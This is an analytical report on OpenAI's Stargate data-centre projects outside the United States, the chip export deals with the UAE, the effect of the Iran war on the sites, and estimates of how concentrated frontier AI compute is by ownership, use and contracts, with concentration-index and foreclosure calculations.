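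The Emirates' two main commitments in return for American chips were to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). MGX has no visible role at the American sites, so any Emirati money there may have come indirectly, through MGX's stake in OpenAI.

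### The dispute over G42 and China

G42 had worried American officials for years. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42, citing the company's links to Huawei and other Chinese firms. G42 denied wrongdoing, and over the following months it said it had sold its Chinese investments and was removing Chinese equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, with security assurances that the American and Emirati governments had helped to negotiate.

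The May 2025 deal revived the argument on a larger scale. Critics in Congress feared that chips would be smuggled on to China, or that Chinese companies would rent them remotely. Some also objected to putting so much computing power under an authoritarian government, even a friendly one. David Sacks replied that server racks weigh a couple of tons each, so an inspector could visit the data centre and count them. He also argued that if America refused to sell, Gulf states would buy from Huawei.

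Counting racks is a good safeguard against smuggling. It doesn't help much with remote use, because an inspector can see that a chip is in its rack but not whose program is running on it. The better safeguard for remote use is that OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, will operate the cluster and should know who its users are, though this works only as long as they stay.

Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirates' national security adviser, controls G42, which owns the site. G42 is therefore much closer to the host state than Oracle or Crusoe is to the American government.

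### How many chips the Emirates may buy

American approval for G42's chips took another six months. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, said the UAE had a "couple of thousand" chips before that (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*).

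The 35,000 chips in G42's November licence are not enough for even the first phase of Stargate UAE, which is to have 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts that phase at 253,000 H100 equivalents. Abilene's Blackwell chips come to about 2.5 H100 equivalents each, and at that rate the phase would need around 100,000 chips. The licensed chips would use about a third of its capacity, or 70 megawatts.

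The rest could come from further licences, or from chips Oracle exports under its own. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of the most advanced Nvidia chips a year. That would just about cover the first phase.

Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt site will have about 2.0 million H100e in the first quarter of 2028, roughly twice what Abilene has, at a cost of $37.9 billion. After the first phase, almost 1.8 million H100e would remain to be installed in a little over a year. That is equivalent to about 700,000 Blackwell chips, or seven years of the reported quota. Because the quota limits the number of chips and not their computing speed, newer chips, which are much faster, would close a good part of the gap. But the projection works only if Nvidia's next generations arrive on time and American officials let the Emirates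 have them.

### Has the first phase opened?

The first 200 megawatts had probably not opened by late November 2026. At the launch, the partners promised to open them in 2026. In December 2025, Al Mubarak narrowed this to the third quarter, with more than 5,000 workers on the site. By June, the expected date was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The third quarter passed without an opening, and in late October G42 still expected the first phase in 2026 but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

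Epoch AI's page, updated on 18 November, listed current capacity as zero and estimated that the first two buildings would be working by 1 December. That estimate is based on old evidence, as the latest satellite image on the page dates from November 2025, when both buildings were only partly built. Epoch AI compared them with a similar data centre in Ajman, another of the emirates, which is more than a year late and now due in December 2026. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind Ajman's but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expects both to be ready at about the same time. This is a sensible way to guess, but it can't account for any problems at the site in 2026.

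Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to be ready sooner than G42, the builder, does. G42 said in October 2025 that it expected to finish in three years, which means late 2028, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028. It assumes that eight more 100-megawatt buildings were started within several months of December 2025 and went up as fast as the first two, but the last image showed no clear sign of any of them. G42 has no obvious reason to understate its speed, so late 2028 looks like the safer date, though the war could delay completion further.

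### The Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

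Six people told Reuters in September that the Emirates were revising the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus. Four said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering air defences and blast-resistant concrete. They might also put some facilities underground, or inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The first gigawatt would probably stay where it is, with added protection.

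G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that it kept the project's details under continuous review. OpenAI said it was making good progress. Neither reply contradicts the report, since the changes mainly affect the 4 gigawatts outside Stargate. Reuters couldn't establish how the changes would affect costs or timing, but splitting up a campus loses some of its advantages. Buildings on a single site can share power plants and fast connections, which matter most for training one large model.

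The debate over G42 had mostly been about whether the chips would leak to China. Few people seem to have asked in public whether an enemy would bomb them. A gigawatt of computers costs $30–38 billion, depending on the estimate, and neither OpenAI nor Nvidia can defend it against an attack.

### How Microsoft took over at Narvik

Norway was meant to host the first European project. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a data centre near Narvik, a port town inside the Arctic Circle with plenty of cheap hydropower and a cool climate. The site was to have 230 megawatts of capacity, with hopes of adding 290 more, and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale would design and build it, and own it equally with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group.

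OpenAI was not going to own any of Stargate Norway. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* says only that the company "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", or buyer of capacity, with the option to take more later. This wording does not commit OpenAI to buying any capacity, and OpenAI named the project before signing an offtake agreement.

OpenAI never signed a deal for Stargate Norway. It wanted about half of the site's 230 megawatts but could not agree on terms with Nscale, according to Quartz, which cites a source who spoke to CNBC. Microsoft was already a customer at the site, with a $6.2 billion commitment. On 15 April 2026, Nscale announced that Microsoft would rent another 30,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips there, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft had made a similar move at Abilene less than three weeks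 earlier.

OpenAI said it was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would get computing power at Narvik through Microsoft. It had already promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, so renting the Norwegian chips this way would count toward that commitment rather than add to it. This makes financial sense, but OpenAI won't have the multi-year claim on particular chips that a direct tenant would have had. As an Azure customer, it gets whatever Microsoft agrees to provide. In its own statement about the deal, Microsoft spoke of serving "Microsoft customers" across Europe.

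The building work is late too. In September 2026 the contractor Hent had contracts for three buildings at Narvik, totalling 100 megawatts, and planned to finish them in 2027 (Fenstad 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*). That is after all 100,000 chips were supposed to be there, and the capacity is less than half of the 230 megawatts if both figures measure power in the same way. Fenstad still lists OpenAI as a customer, which is fair if OpenAI rents through Microsoft. He also describes Nscale itself as Aker-owned, so the plan for equal shares may have changed.

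Losing OpenAI does not seem to have hurt Nscale's order book. Microsoft and Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, account for about 85% of the value of its contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). But Nscale has struggled to deliver. At the end of August only about 25,000 of the 461,000 chips it had under contract were active, and another of its Norwegian sites, at Glomfjord, was six months behind schedule.

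### Britain

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025, again with Nscale and Nvidia. The project was to start with up to 8,000 chips and perhaps grow to 31,000. At Abilene's ratio of power to chips, those would need about 16 and 64 megawatts, so even the larger version would have been a thirteenth the size of Abilene.

OpenAI paused its British project in April 2026 and blamed high energy costs and regulation. Industrial electricity is very expensive in Britain, but power is cheap at Narvik, where OpenAI also failed to sign that month, so energy prices can't explain both decisions. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was more careful about new commitments. Quartz describes both retreats as part of wider cutbacks at OpenAI, although the company still told investors it would spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030.

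Nscale has also had trouble with other customers in Britain. Røise (2026) reported in *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* that Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 as the main customer of Nscale's first British data centre, after several delays. That site is in Loughton, Essex, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*, and was never part of Stargate UK. Even so, OpenAI might have had to wait for its British chips whatever it decided in April.

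### The other countries

Argentina has the biggest gap between announcement and result. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia of up to 500 megawatts, which could cost as much as $25 billion. The project was supposed to use the generous tax terms that President Javier Milei's government had created for large investments, but by May 2026 there was still no formal application.

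The Indian plan is more concrete because its builder has money of its own. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to become a customer of a Tata group data-centre business, starting with 100 megawatts and possibly growing to one gigawatt. In South Korea, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK in October 2025 that covered possible data centres. OpenAI also wanted advanced memory chips for Stargate as a whole, and Samsung and SK make most of the world's supply, so Korea may matter more as a supplier than as a host.

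The German and Japanese arrangements are mostly for selling software. In Germany, the software company SAP planned to offer OpenAI's models to public bodies from 2026, running them in a cloud that an SAP subsidiary operates with Microsoft's technology. SAP planned to expand that cloud's capacity to 4,000 chips, about 1% of the number at Abilene. In Japan, OpenAI and SoftBank set up a joint company to sell OpenAI's tools to businesses.

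| Country | Promise | Status at last report | Present user |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 1 GW, with the first 200 MW in 2026 | Under construction, no capacity listed in November 2026 | None known; OpenAI is due to use it |
| Norway | 230 MW and 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 | Under construction, with 100 MW due in 2027 | None yet at the new buildings; Microsoft has the contract and OpenAI plans to rent from it |
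| United Kingdom | 8,000 chips, later perhaps 31,000 | Paused in April 2026 | None |
| Argentina | Up to 500 MW | Letter of intent, no formal application by May 2026 | None |
| India | 100 MW, later perhaps 1 GW | Agreement with Tata, February 2026 | None known |
| South Korea | Data centres with Samsung and SK | Letters of intent, October 2025 | None known |
| Germany | OpenAI's models for public bodies, on SAP's cloud | Announced September 2025, for launch in 2026 | German public bodies, if launched |
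| Japan | A joint company with SoftBank | Sells software | Japanese businesses |

### Who controls a site when OpenAI leaves

Nscale owned the Narvik site, had the power supply and could choose its customers, so when talks with OpenAI failed, it leased the space to Microsoft. OpenAI had no contract that would have let it object, and the Norwegian government appears to have had no say in the choice of tenant.

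Narvik was also the second site, after Abilene, where someone else quickly took capacity that OpenAI had given up. This partly supports Nvidia's argument that a good site can find a new tenant, but only about 115 megawatts were at stake at Narvik, and the new tenant was already there. The British project found no replacement. Nobody had built much for a new tenant to take over, and any new tenant would have faced the same electricity prices.

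In Abu Dhabi the owner would have less control. If OpenAI left, G42 would keep the buildings and probably the chips, and it is already talking to other American companies about the rest of the campus. But the US Commerce Department attached security and reporting conditions to G42's export approval, and it decides on every later shipment. A data centre has to replace its chips every few years to stay near the frontier, so G42 would need the US government's consent to keep the site up to date, even if it owned everything there. The US government would care a great deal about who the new tenant was.

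OpenAI has the least control over the sites but also the least to lose. As far as is known, it could withdraw from Narvik and Britain without owing rent. The builder bears the costs of a cancelled project, along with local governments that have planned roads, grid connections and jobs around it.

### What the hosts have gained

The Emirates have gained the most so far, and much of that gain doesn't depend on the new cluster. On 2 November 2026, Altman attended the signing of several agreements with OpenAI in Abu Dhabi (Gulf News, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, 2026). The state oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's models in its operations, and Mubadala will use them to analyse investments. A government pilot already converts food import regulations into a form that AI can check applications against, and officials make the final decisions. The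 pilot runs OpenAI's models on chips inside the country, probably in another data centre, since Stargate UAE was not known to be open.

An installation much smaller than a gigawatt is evidently enough to run OpenAI's models in the Emirates. The large cluster could add capacity to serve other countries, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, hopes to make AI services an Emirati export. G42 has named no foreign customers and published no revenue forecast. If it exports access to GPT models, it would in effect be reselling an American product, which may be good business but would leave the Emirates dependent on OpenAI.

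If OpenAI stopped cooperating, the Emirates would still have the power plants, the buildings, engineers with experience of running them, and very probably several billion dollars' worth of chips. They could use these to run open-weight models, which anyone can download, or to train their own. They would lose GPT, the most advanced part of their current capability.

Norway's gains are smaller. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reports that Nscale has formed a joint venture with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to run the Narvik buildings. Some of the operating skill and income should therefore stay in the area. Nscale and Aker also promised priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers, with the surplus going to users elsewhere in northern Europe. Priority access helps only if capacity is left, and Microsoft has now contracted for the capacity OpenAI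 wanted, in addition to what Microsoft already had. Unless Nscale reserves some chips for local users or builds the extra 290 megawatts, Norway will mainly have exchanged one possible foreign tenant for another.

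## How concentrated is frontier compute?

How concentrated frontier compute is depends on whether one measures ownership, use or future spending commitments. At the end of 2025, five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute. The five largest frontier developers, only two of which belong to those companies, used about 38% of the compute that was running. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the money that customers have promised the largest American cloud companies for future years. OpenAI used about 11% of running compute, mostly in data centres outside the Stargate campuses.

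### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. It starts from sales of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and of the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, then divides them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports.

Google owns the most AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its share at a quarter of the world's total, or about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), of which Google's own TPU chips supply almost 4 million. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million H100e, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to an article on longform.social that cites Epoch AI.

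OpenAI barely appears in these figures because Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company, not the developer renting them. Abilene's chips therefore count as Oracle's. By this measure, Stargate makes ownership slightly less concentrated among the hyperscalers, because most of its chips go to the smallest of them. Abilene now holds about as much compute as Oracle owned in total at the end of 2025.

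Which companies can build a frontier model this year depends on which chips they can use, whether they own or lease them. Oracle, for example, can't train a model on the chips it has rented to OpenAI while the lease is running. Ownership matters most when a lease ends or a deal falls through, as at Narvik, where Nscale chose the next tenant.

### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the estimates below for December 2025. They cover all the chips a developer could use for research, training or inference, including idle ones. The last column assumes 16 million H100e were running worldwide.

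| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of the five | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

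OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over time, which it gave in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts into a number of chips. Epoch AI assigns a 90% chance that the figure is IT power and a 10% chance that it covers whole sites. Its median estimate is 1.95 gigawatts after allowing for rounding and other errors.

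OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match what Nvidia had recently been selling. An H100, including its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. A newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but is 2.5 times as fast. Across OpenAI's mix of old and new chips, one megawatt powers roughly 890 H100 equivalents (H100e), so 1,950 megawatts powers about 1.74 million.

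OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at that year's rental prices implies 1.64 million H100e by December. The estimate based on power uses different inputs and agrees to within 6%, so the figure is probably about right. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000.

The spending method is easiest to follow for Anthropic at the end of 2024. Anthropic was then spending at an annual rate of about $3.6 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that one H100e cost it about $1.95 an hour, or $17,100 a year. Dividing the annual spending by the annual cost of one H100e gives about 210,000 H100e.

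Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. OpenAI had an interest in making a rival look small, but if anything the estimate looks too high, because it gives Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power while Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. That gap could arise because Anthropic uses cheaper chips and may have added much of its capacity late in the year. There is also physical evidence from two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, which together probably gave Anthropic 500,000–700,000 H100e. Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere.

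Google DeepMind's compute is much harder to estimate, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of Google's 5 million H100e, or about 3.4 million, were running in December. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's AI compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the Cloud half, mostly through businesses using its Gemini models, and for 57% of the other half. That makes 46% of the running total, or 1.58 million H100e.

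It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind was ahead. DeepMind would have matched OpenAI with 51% of Google's running chips instead of 46%, and Epoch AI considers any share from a third to two-thirds plausible. DeepMind's interval in the table contains all of OpenAI's.

The ranking might also be different for compute used to develop new models. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference, which left around 900,000 H100e for research and training. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports its spending on shared AI research, which Epoch AI takes as weak evidence that DeepMind had about a million H100e.

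Meta's figure depends on a similar guess, that its superintelligence lab uses about half of its running chips and the rest are mostly used to select posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain, because nearly all its chips were at two campuses near Memphis and SpaceX has published details of them. Epoch AI still gives two figures for it, 615,000 and 635,000, apparently because it isn't sure whether a second batch of chips had started running by the end of the year.

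Epoch AI's figures for 2026 are only partial. By the middle of the year, SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e for its own use, excluding the roughly 280,000 at its older Memphis campus, which it rented to Anthropic. The deal changed how much compute each company could use, but not how much it owned.

### The concentration index

US competition authorities generally measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. The index is close to zero in a market of many small firms and 10,000 in a monopoly. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* classifies markets with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

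Suppose first that the five developers are the whole market:

28.45² + 25.84² + 19.42² + 16.26² + 10.04² ≈ 2,220

This is over the threshold for a highly concentrated market, but any market of five firms would be, because the lowest score five firms can have is 2,000, when they are all equal in size. Defining the market as these five developers therefore guarantees the result. The wide intervals also make little difference. If DeepMind's compute was at the top of its range, the index would be about 2,450.

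Now suppose that the market is all the AI compute running in the world. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a larger total than its January count of 15 million. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running. The same five developers then contribute only about 325 to the index:

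10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325

If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the five contribute about 580. Other users would add to either figure, but a single additional user would need 38% of the world's compute, more than Google owns, to lift the first figure above 1,800.

The threshold applies to mergers, and exceeding it is not in itself illegal. The authorities presume a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The rise equals twice the product of the two firms' market shares.

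If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the index among the five developers would rise by about 1,100 and the merged company would have 48% of their compute, so the authorities would presume that the merger was unlawful. They would not presume this if the index were measured across the whole world's compute, because it would rise by about 160 but stay far below 1,800, and the merged company would have 18%.

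The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), so 2,220 would not have triggered the presumption then. The Biden administration lowered the threshold in 2023, and Trump's officials kept the new guidelines, the law firm Vedder reported.

The index is useful here only as a description. Stargate isn't a merger, so none of this determines whether it is lawful. The narrow market better reflects who can train a frontier model now. Meta could train a language model on the chips that select posts for Instagram, but it already has a very profitable use for them. The wide market is more relevant to whether a new developer could find enough compute, because more than half of the running chips probably had other owners, many of whom rent chips out as a business.

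Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its use when both are measured as shares of the world total. The five hyperscalers contribute about 1,240 to an index of ownership concentration, nearly four times what the five developers contribute to an index of use concentration.

Cloud revenue is another way to define the market, but it is a poor guide to frontier compute because it includes a great deal of ordinary business computing. According to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), spending on cloud infrastructure was $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon still led, but its share had fallen three percentage points in a year while Google's had risen three. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time.

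### Chinese developers and other gaps

All five developers in Epoch AI's estimates are American. Epoch AI (2026) attributes this to the limits of its research so far, but believes these five did have the most compute. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or about a million H100e, roughly what Meta's lab alone was using. If four Chinese developers shared all of it equally, adding them to the American five would still lower the HHI to about 1,690, just below the threshold.

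Chinese developers may have more than this, because the 5% excludes smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling reaches the millions of chips needed to significantly narrow the gap with the American hyperscalers.

Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own large models, but Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much compute they use for this. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic includes the chips on which cloud companies run its models for their own customers, but its figure for OpenAI probably excludes the equivalent chips at Microsoft, which could raise it by as much as 25%. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic may therefore be larger than the table shows, although OpenAI doesn't control those extra chips and can't move them to research.

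H100e is also an imperfect unit because it ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, so H100e figures are a weaker guide to how many users a developer can serve.

### Contracts for future capacity

Compute looks more concentrated when measured by signed contracts than by current use. A cloud company's backlog is contracted revenue it has not yet earned. Bob Evans, founder of the trade site Cloud Wars, put the early 2026 backlogs at $638 billion for Oracle, $627 billion for Microsoft, $462 billion for Google Cloud and $364 billion for Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI and Anthropic account for roughly half of the combined $2.09 trillion, according to a report by The Information summarised in Telecomlive's *Two of the biggest cash-burning AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI*.

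Two customers that together account for half of a market add at least 1,250 points to its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (2 × 25²), and more if their shares are unequal. If shares are measured by current use of the world's compute, the same two companies add about 170 points.

One customer, OpenAI, accounts for much of the recent growth in Microsoft's backlog, which rose by $310 billion over the year to $678 billion in mid-2026. Microsoft said that growth was only 25% excluding OpenAI. Tunguz, a venture investor, attributes some $220 billion of the increase to OpenAI.

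Backlogs overstate how concentrated compute will be. They only include contracted capacity, and Google and Meta don't need contracts to supply their own labs, so most of the capacity those labs will use is missing from the total. Customers can also renegotiate their contracts.

OpenAI also leads Anthropic in contracted capacity, but Anthropic could still catch up. OpenAI had over 10 gigawatts under contract in April 2026 and has since added the 8 gigawatts at PORTS-Pike. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed in November for another 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years. Anthropic has agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and about 3.5 from Google and Broadcom, according to InterCapital.

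OpenAI's projected compute spending to 2030 has also grown, from the $600 billion it gave investors in February to $856 billion in a July 2026 presentation, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan warns that the July figure covers "computing power and infrastructure", so some of the increase may come from a wider definition.

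### Could two developers take most of the world's compute?

Epoch AI worked through a simple projection in May 2026. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's running compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Each year their share is then multiplied by 4/3:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles when (4/3)^t = 2, so t = ln 2 ÷ ln (4/3) ≈ 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5.

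| Years from the start | Share of world compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |

The starting point is reasonable. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the two companies had 18% of 16 million H100e, or 24% of 12 million. The growth rates match those of 2025, when OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold and the world's about threefold. They still look plausible for 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025, and newer chips give more compute per dollar.

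Epoch AI calls the projection naive, and it becomes less believable with each year it covers. For it to hold, annual growth in everyone else's compute would have to slow from 2.75-fold in the first year to about 1.3-fold in the fifth. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would have to nearly stop expanding or rent most of their new chips to two competitors. Google already rents chips to Anthropic, but it also wants DeepMind to outcompete other labs.

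The result is also very sensitive to the growth rates, because it depends on the small difference between them.

| Growth of the two developers per year | Growth of the world per year | Time for their share to double |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 years |
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years |
| 3.35× | 3× | 6.3 years |
| 3× | 3× | Never |

The 3.35 in the third row is based on OpenAI's forecast that it would reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity would grow from 1.9 gigawatts at about 2.5-fold a year, down from about threefold before. In the past, better chips turned threefold growth in power into fourfold growth in compute. The same improvement would turn 2.5-fold growth into about 3.35-fold. If Anthropic grew at that rate too, the doubling would take until about 2032.

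OpenAI may not reach even that. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported three days after the November elections that OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027. New restrictions on data centres could slow its rivals as well, in which case its share might not change much.

Money also limits growth in compute. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once a few developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If the other three developers grew as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic, all five would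 reach that limit in a little over three years.

### Stargate's part in OpenAI's growth

OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Abilene, the only Stargate campus running by then, had at most about 200 megawatts, roughly a tenth of OpenAI's total and 15% of what it added in 2025. The rest came from other data centres, mainly those of Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI defines Stargate more broadly, which would make Stargate's share larger.

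Abilene's share of OpenAI's computing capacity probably stayed about the same in 2026. Some outside forecasters expected OpenAI to have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year, and the finished campus would provide about 15% of that.

The planned sites are much larger. The five unfinished American campuses are due to add 5.9 gigawatts of IT power by the end of 2028, three times OpenAI's total use at the end of 2025. If they hold as many H100e per gigawatt as Epoch AI expects at Shackelford County, they will have about 15 million. Abilene brings the total to 16 million, as many as were running worldwide in December 2025.

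If the world's compute triples every year, it will reach about 430 million H100e by the end of 2028, and the six campuses will have less than 4% of it. If it only doubles every year, it will reach 128 million, and they will have about 13%. Later campuses may get faster chips than Shackelford's, which would raise both shares somewhat. Even so, the six campuses alone would at best keep OpenAI near the 11% it had in 2025. To take a much larger share by the end of 2028, OpenAI would have to get most of its growth from other suppliers. PORTS-Pike will be bigger than the six campuses together, but almost all of it is due after 2028.

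## Does tying compute to OpenAI shut rivals out?

OpenAI's contracts have not shut out its established rivals. Anthropic owned almost no chips when Stargate launched, yet by October 2026 it had committed to buy more than $540 billion of compute. Anthropic seems to have paid a premium for some of this compute, and it rents mostly from companies that also compete with it. New companies and universities are much worse placed to train a frontier model, but that was already true before Stargate.

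### How foreclosure would work

Economists speak of foreclosure when a firm denies its rivals an input or a market they need in order to compete. The case against Stargate would go like this:

1. Manufacturers can't quickly make more chips, memory or turbines, and utilities can't quickly connect more sites to the grid.
2. OpenAI and its suppliers sign long contracts that take a large part of what there is.
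3. Other developers have to wait, or pay more for what is left.
4. With more compute, OpenAI releases better models, serves more customers and earns more.
5. It spends the money on the next round of contracts, and the gap widens.

OpenAI describes a more favorable version of this loop, its "AI flywheel," in which compute improves the models, better models bring in users and revenue, and the revenue buys more compute. Its description doesn't cover the effect on other buyers waiting for compute.

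Tying compute to OpenAI would shut rivals out only if OpenAI had exclusive use of the capacity and suppliers couldn't add much more when prices rose. Rivals would also have to lack a good substitute, and any capacity OpenAI didn't need would have to stay off the market.

### Who may use the sites

The launch statement promised infrastructure "for OpenAI", and two days later the Financial Times reported that Stargate would serve OpenAI exclusively (Shah, 2025, *Stargate artificial intelligence project to exclusively serve OpenAI, FT reports*). An insider told the newspaper that the partners did not intend to become a data-centre provider (heise, *Stargate project should only benefit OpenAI*). GZERO Media's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* argued that OpenAI's "operational responsibility" could give it an advantage even if the partners let other developers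 in.

The joint venture never built anything to share, but separate contracts still give OpenAI exclusive use of some data centers, including the whole of Abilene. Its suppliers also work with rivals, though. Oracle and CoreWeave have both signed large cloud deals with Meta, according to Epoch AI, and CoreWeave also supplies Anthropic. Rivals that can't use OpenAI's data centers can therefore ask the same companies for capacity elsewhere.

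Microsoft's old exclusivity instead limited where OpenAI could buy compute. In January 2025 Microsoft reduced it to a right of first refusal on new capacity and approved OpenAI's plans to build more elsewhere, mainly for research and training (Microsoft, 2025). It kept its exclusivity over OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal that October, in the agreement that included OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment. In April 2026 Microsoft announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, and that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs to 2032, would no longer be exclusive (Microsoft, 2026).

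These changes let OpenAI compete for capacity from cloud companies that already supplied its rivals. It signed with Anthropic's two main suppliers, Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. But in November 2025 Anthropic also committed to buy $30 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, which promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Microsoft made this deal even though, as a large shareholder in OpenAI, it had perhaps the strongest reason of any cloud company to deny computing capacity to OpenAI's main rival.

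### Can suppliers make more?

How much a big buyer hurts everyone else depends on how sellers and other buyers respond to price. Economists measure the response as an elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. If OpenAI suddenly places an extra order, the price rises by roughly:

price rise = extra order as a share of the market ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

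Suppose the order is 10% of the market and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, both invented figures. If suppliers can't add capacity, rents rise by 20%. If they add 1.5% more capacity for each 1% increase in rents, the rise is only 5%.

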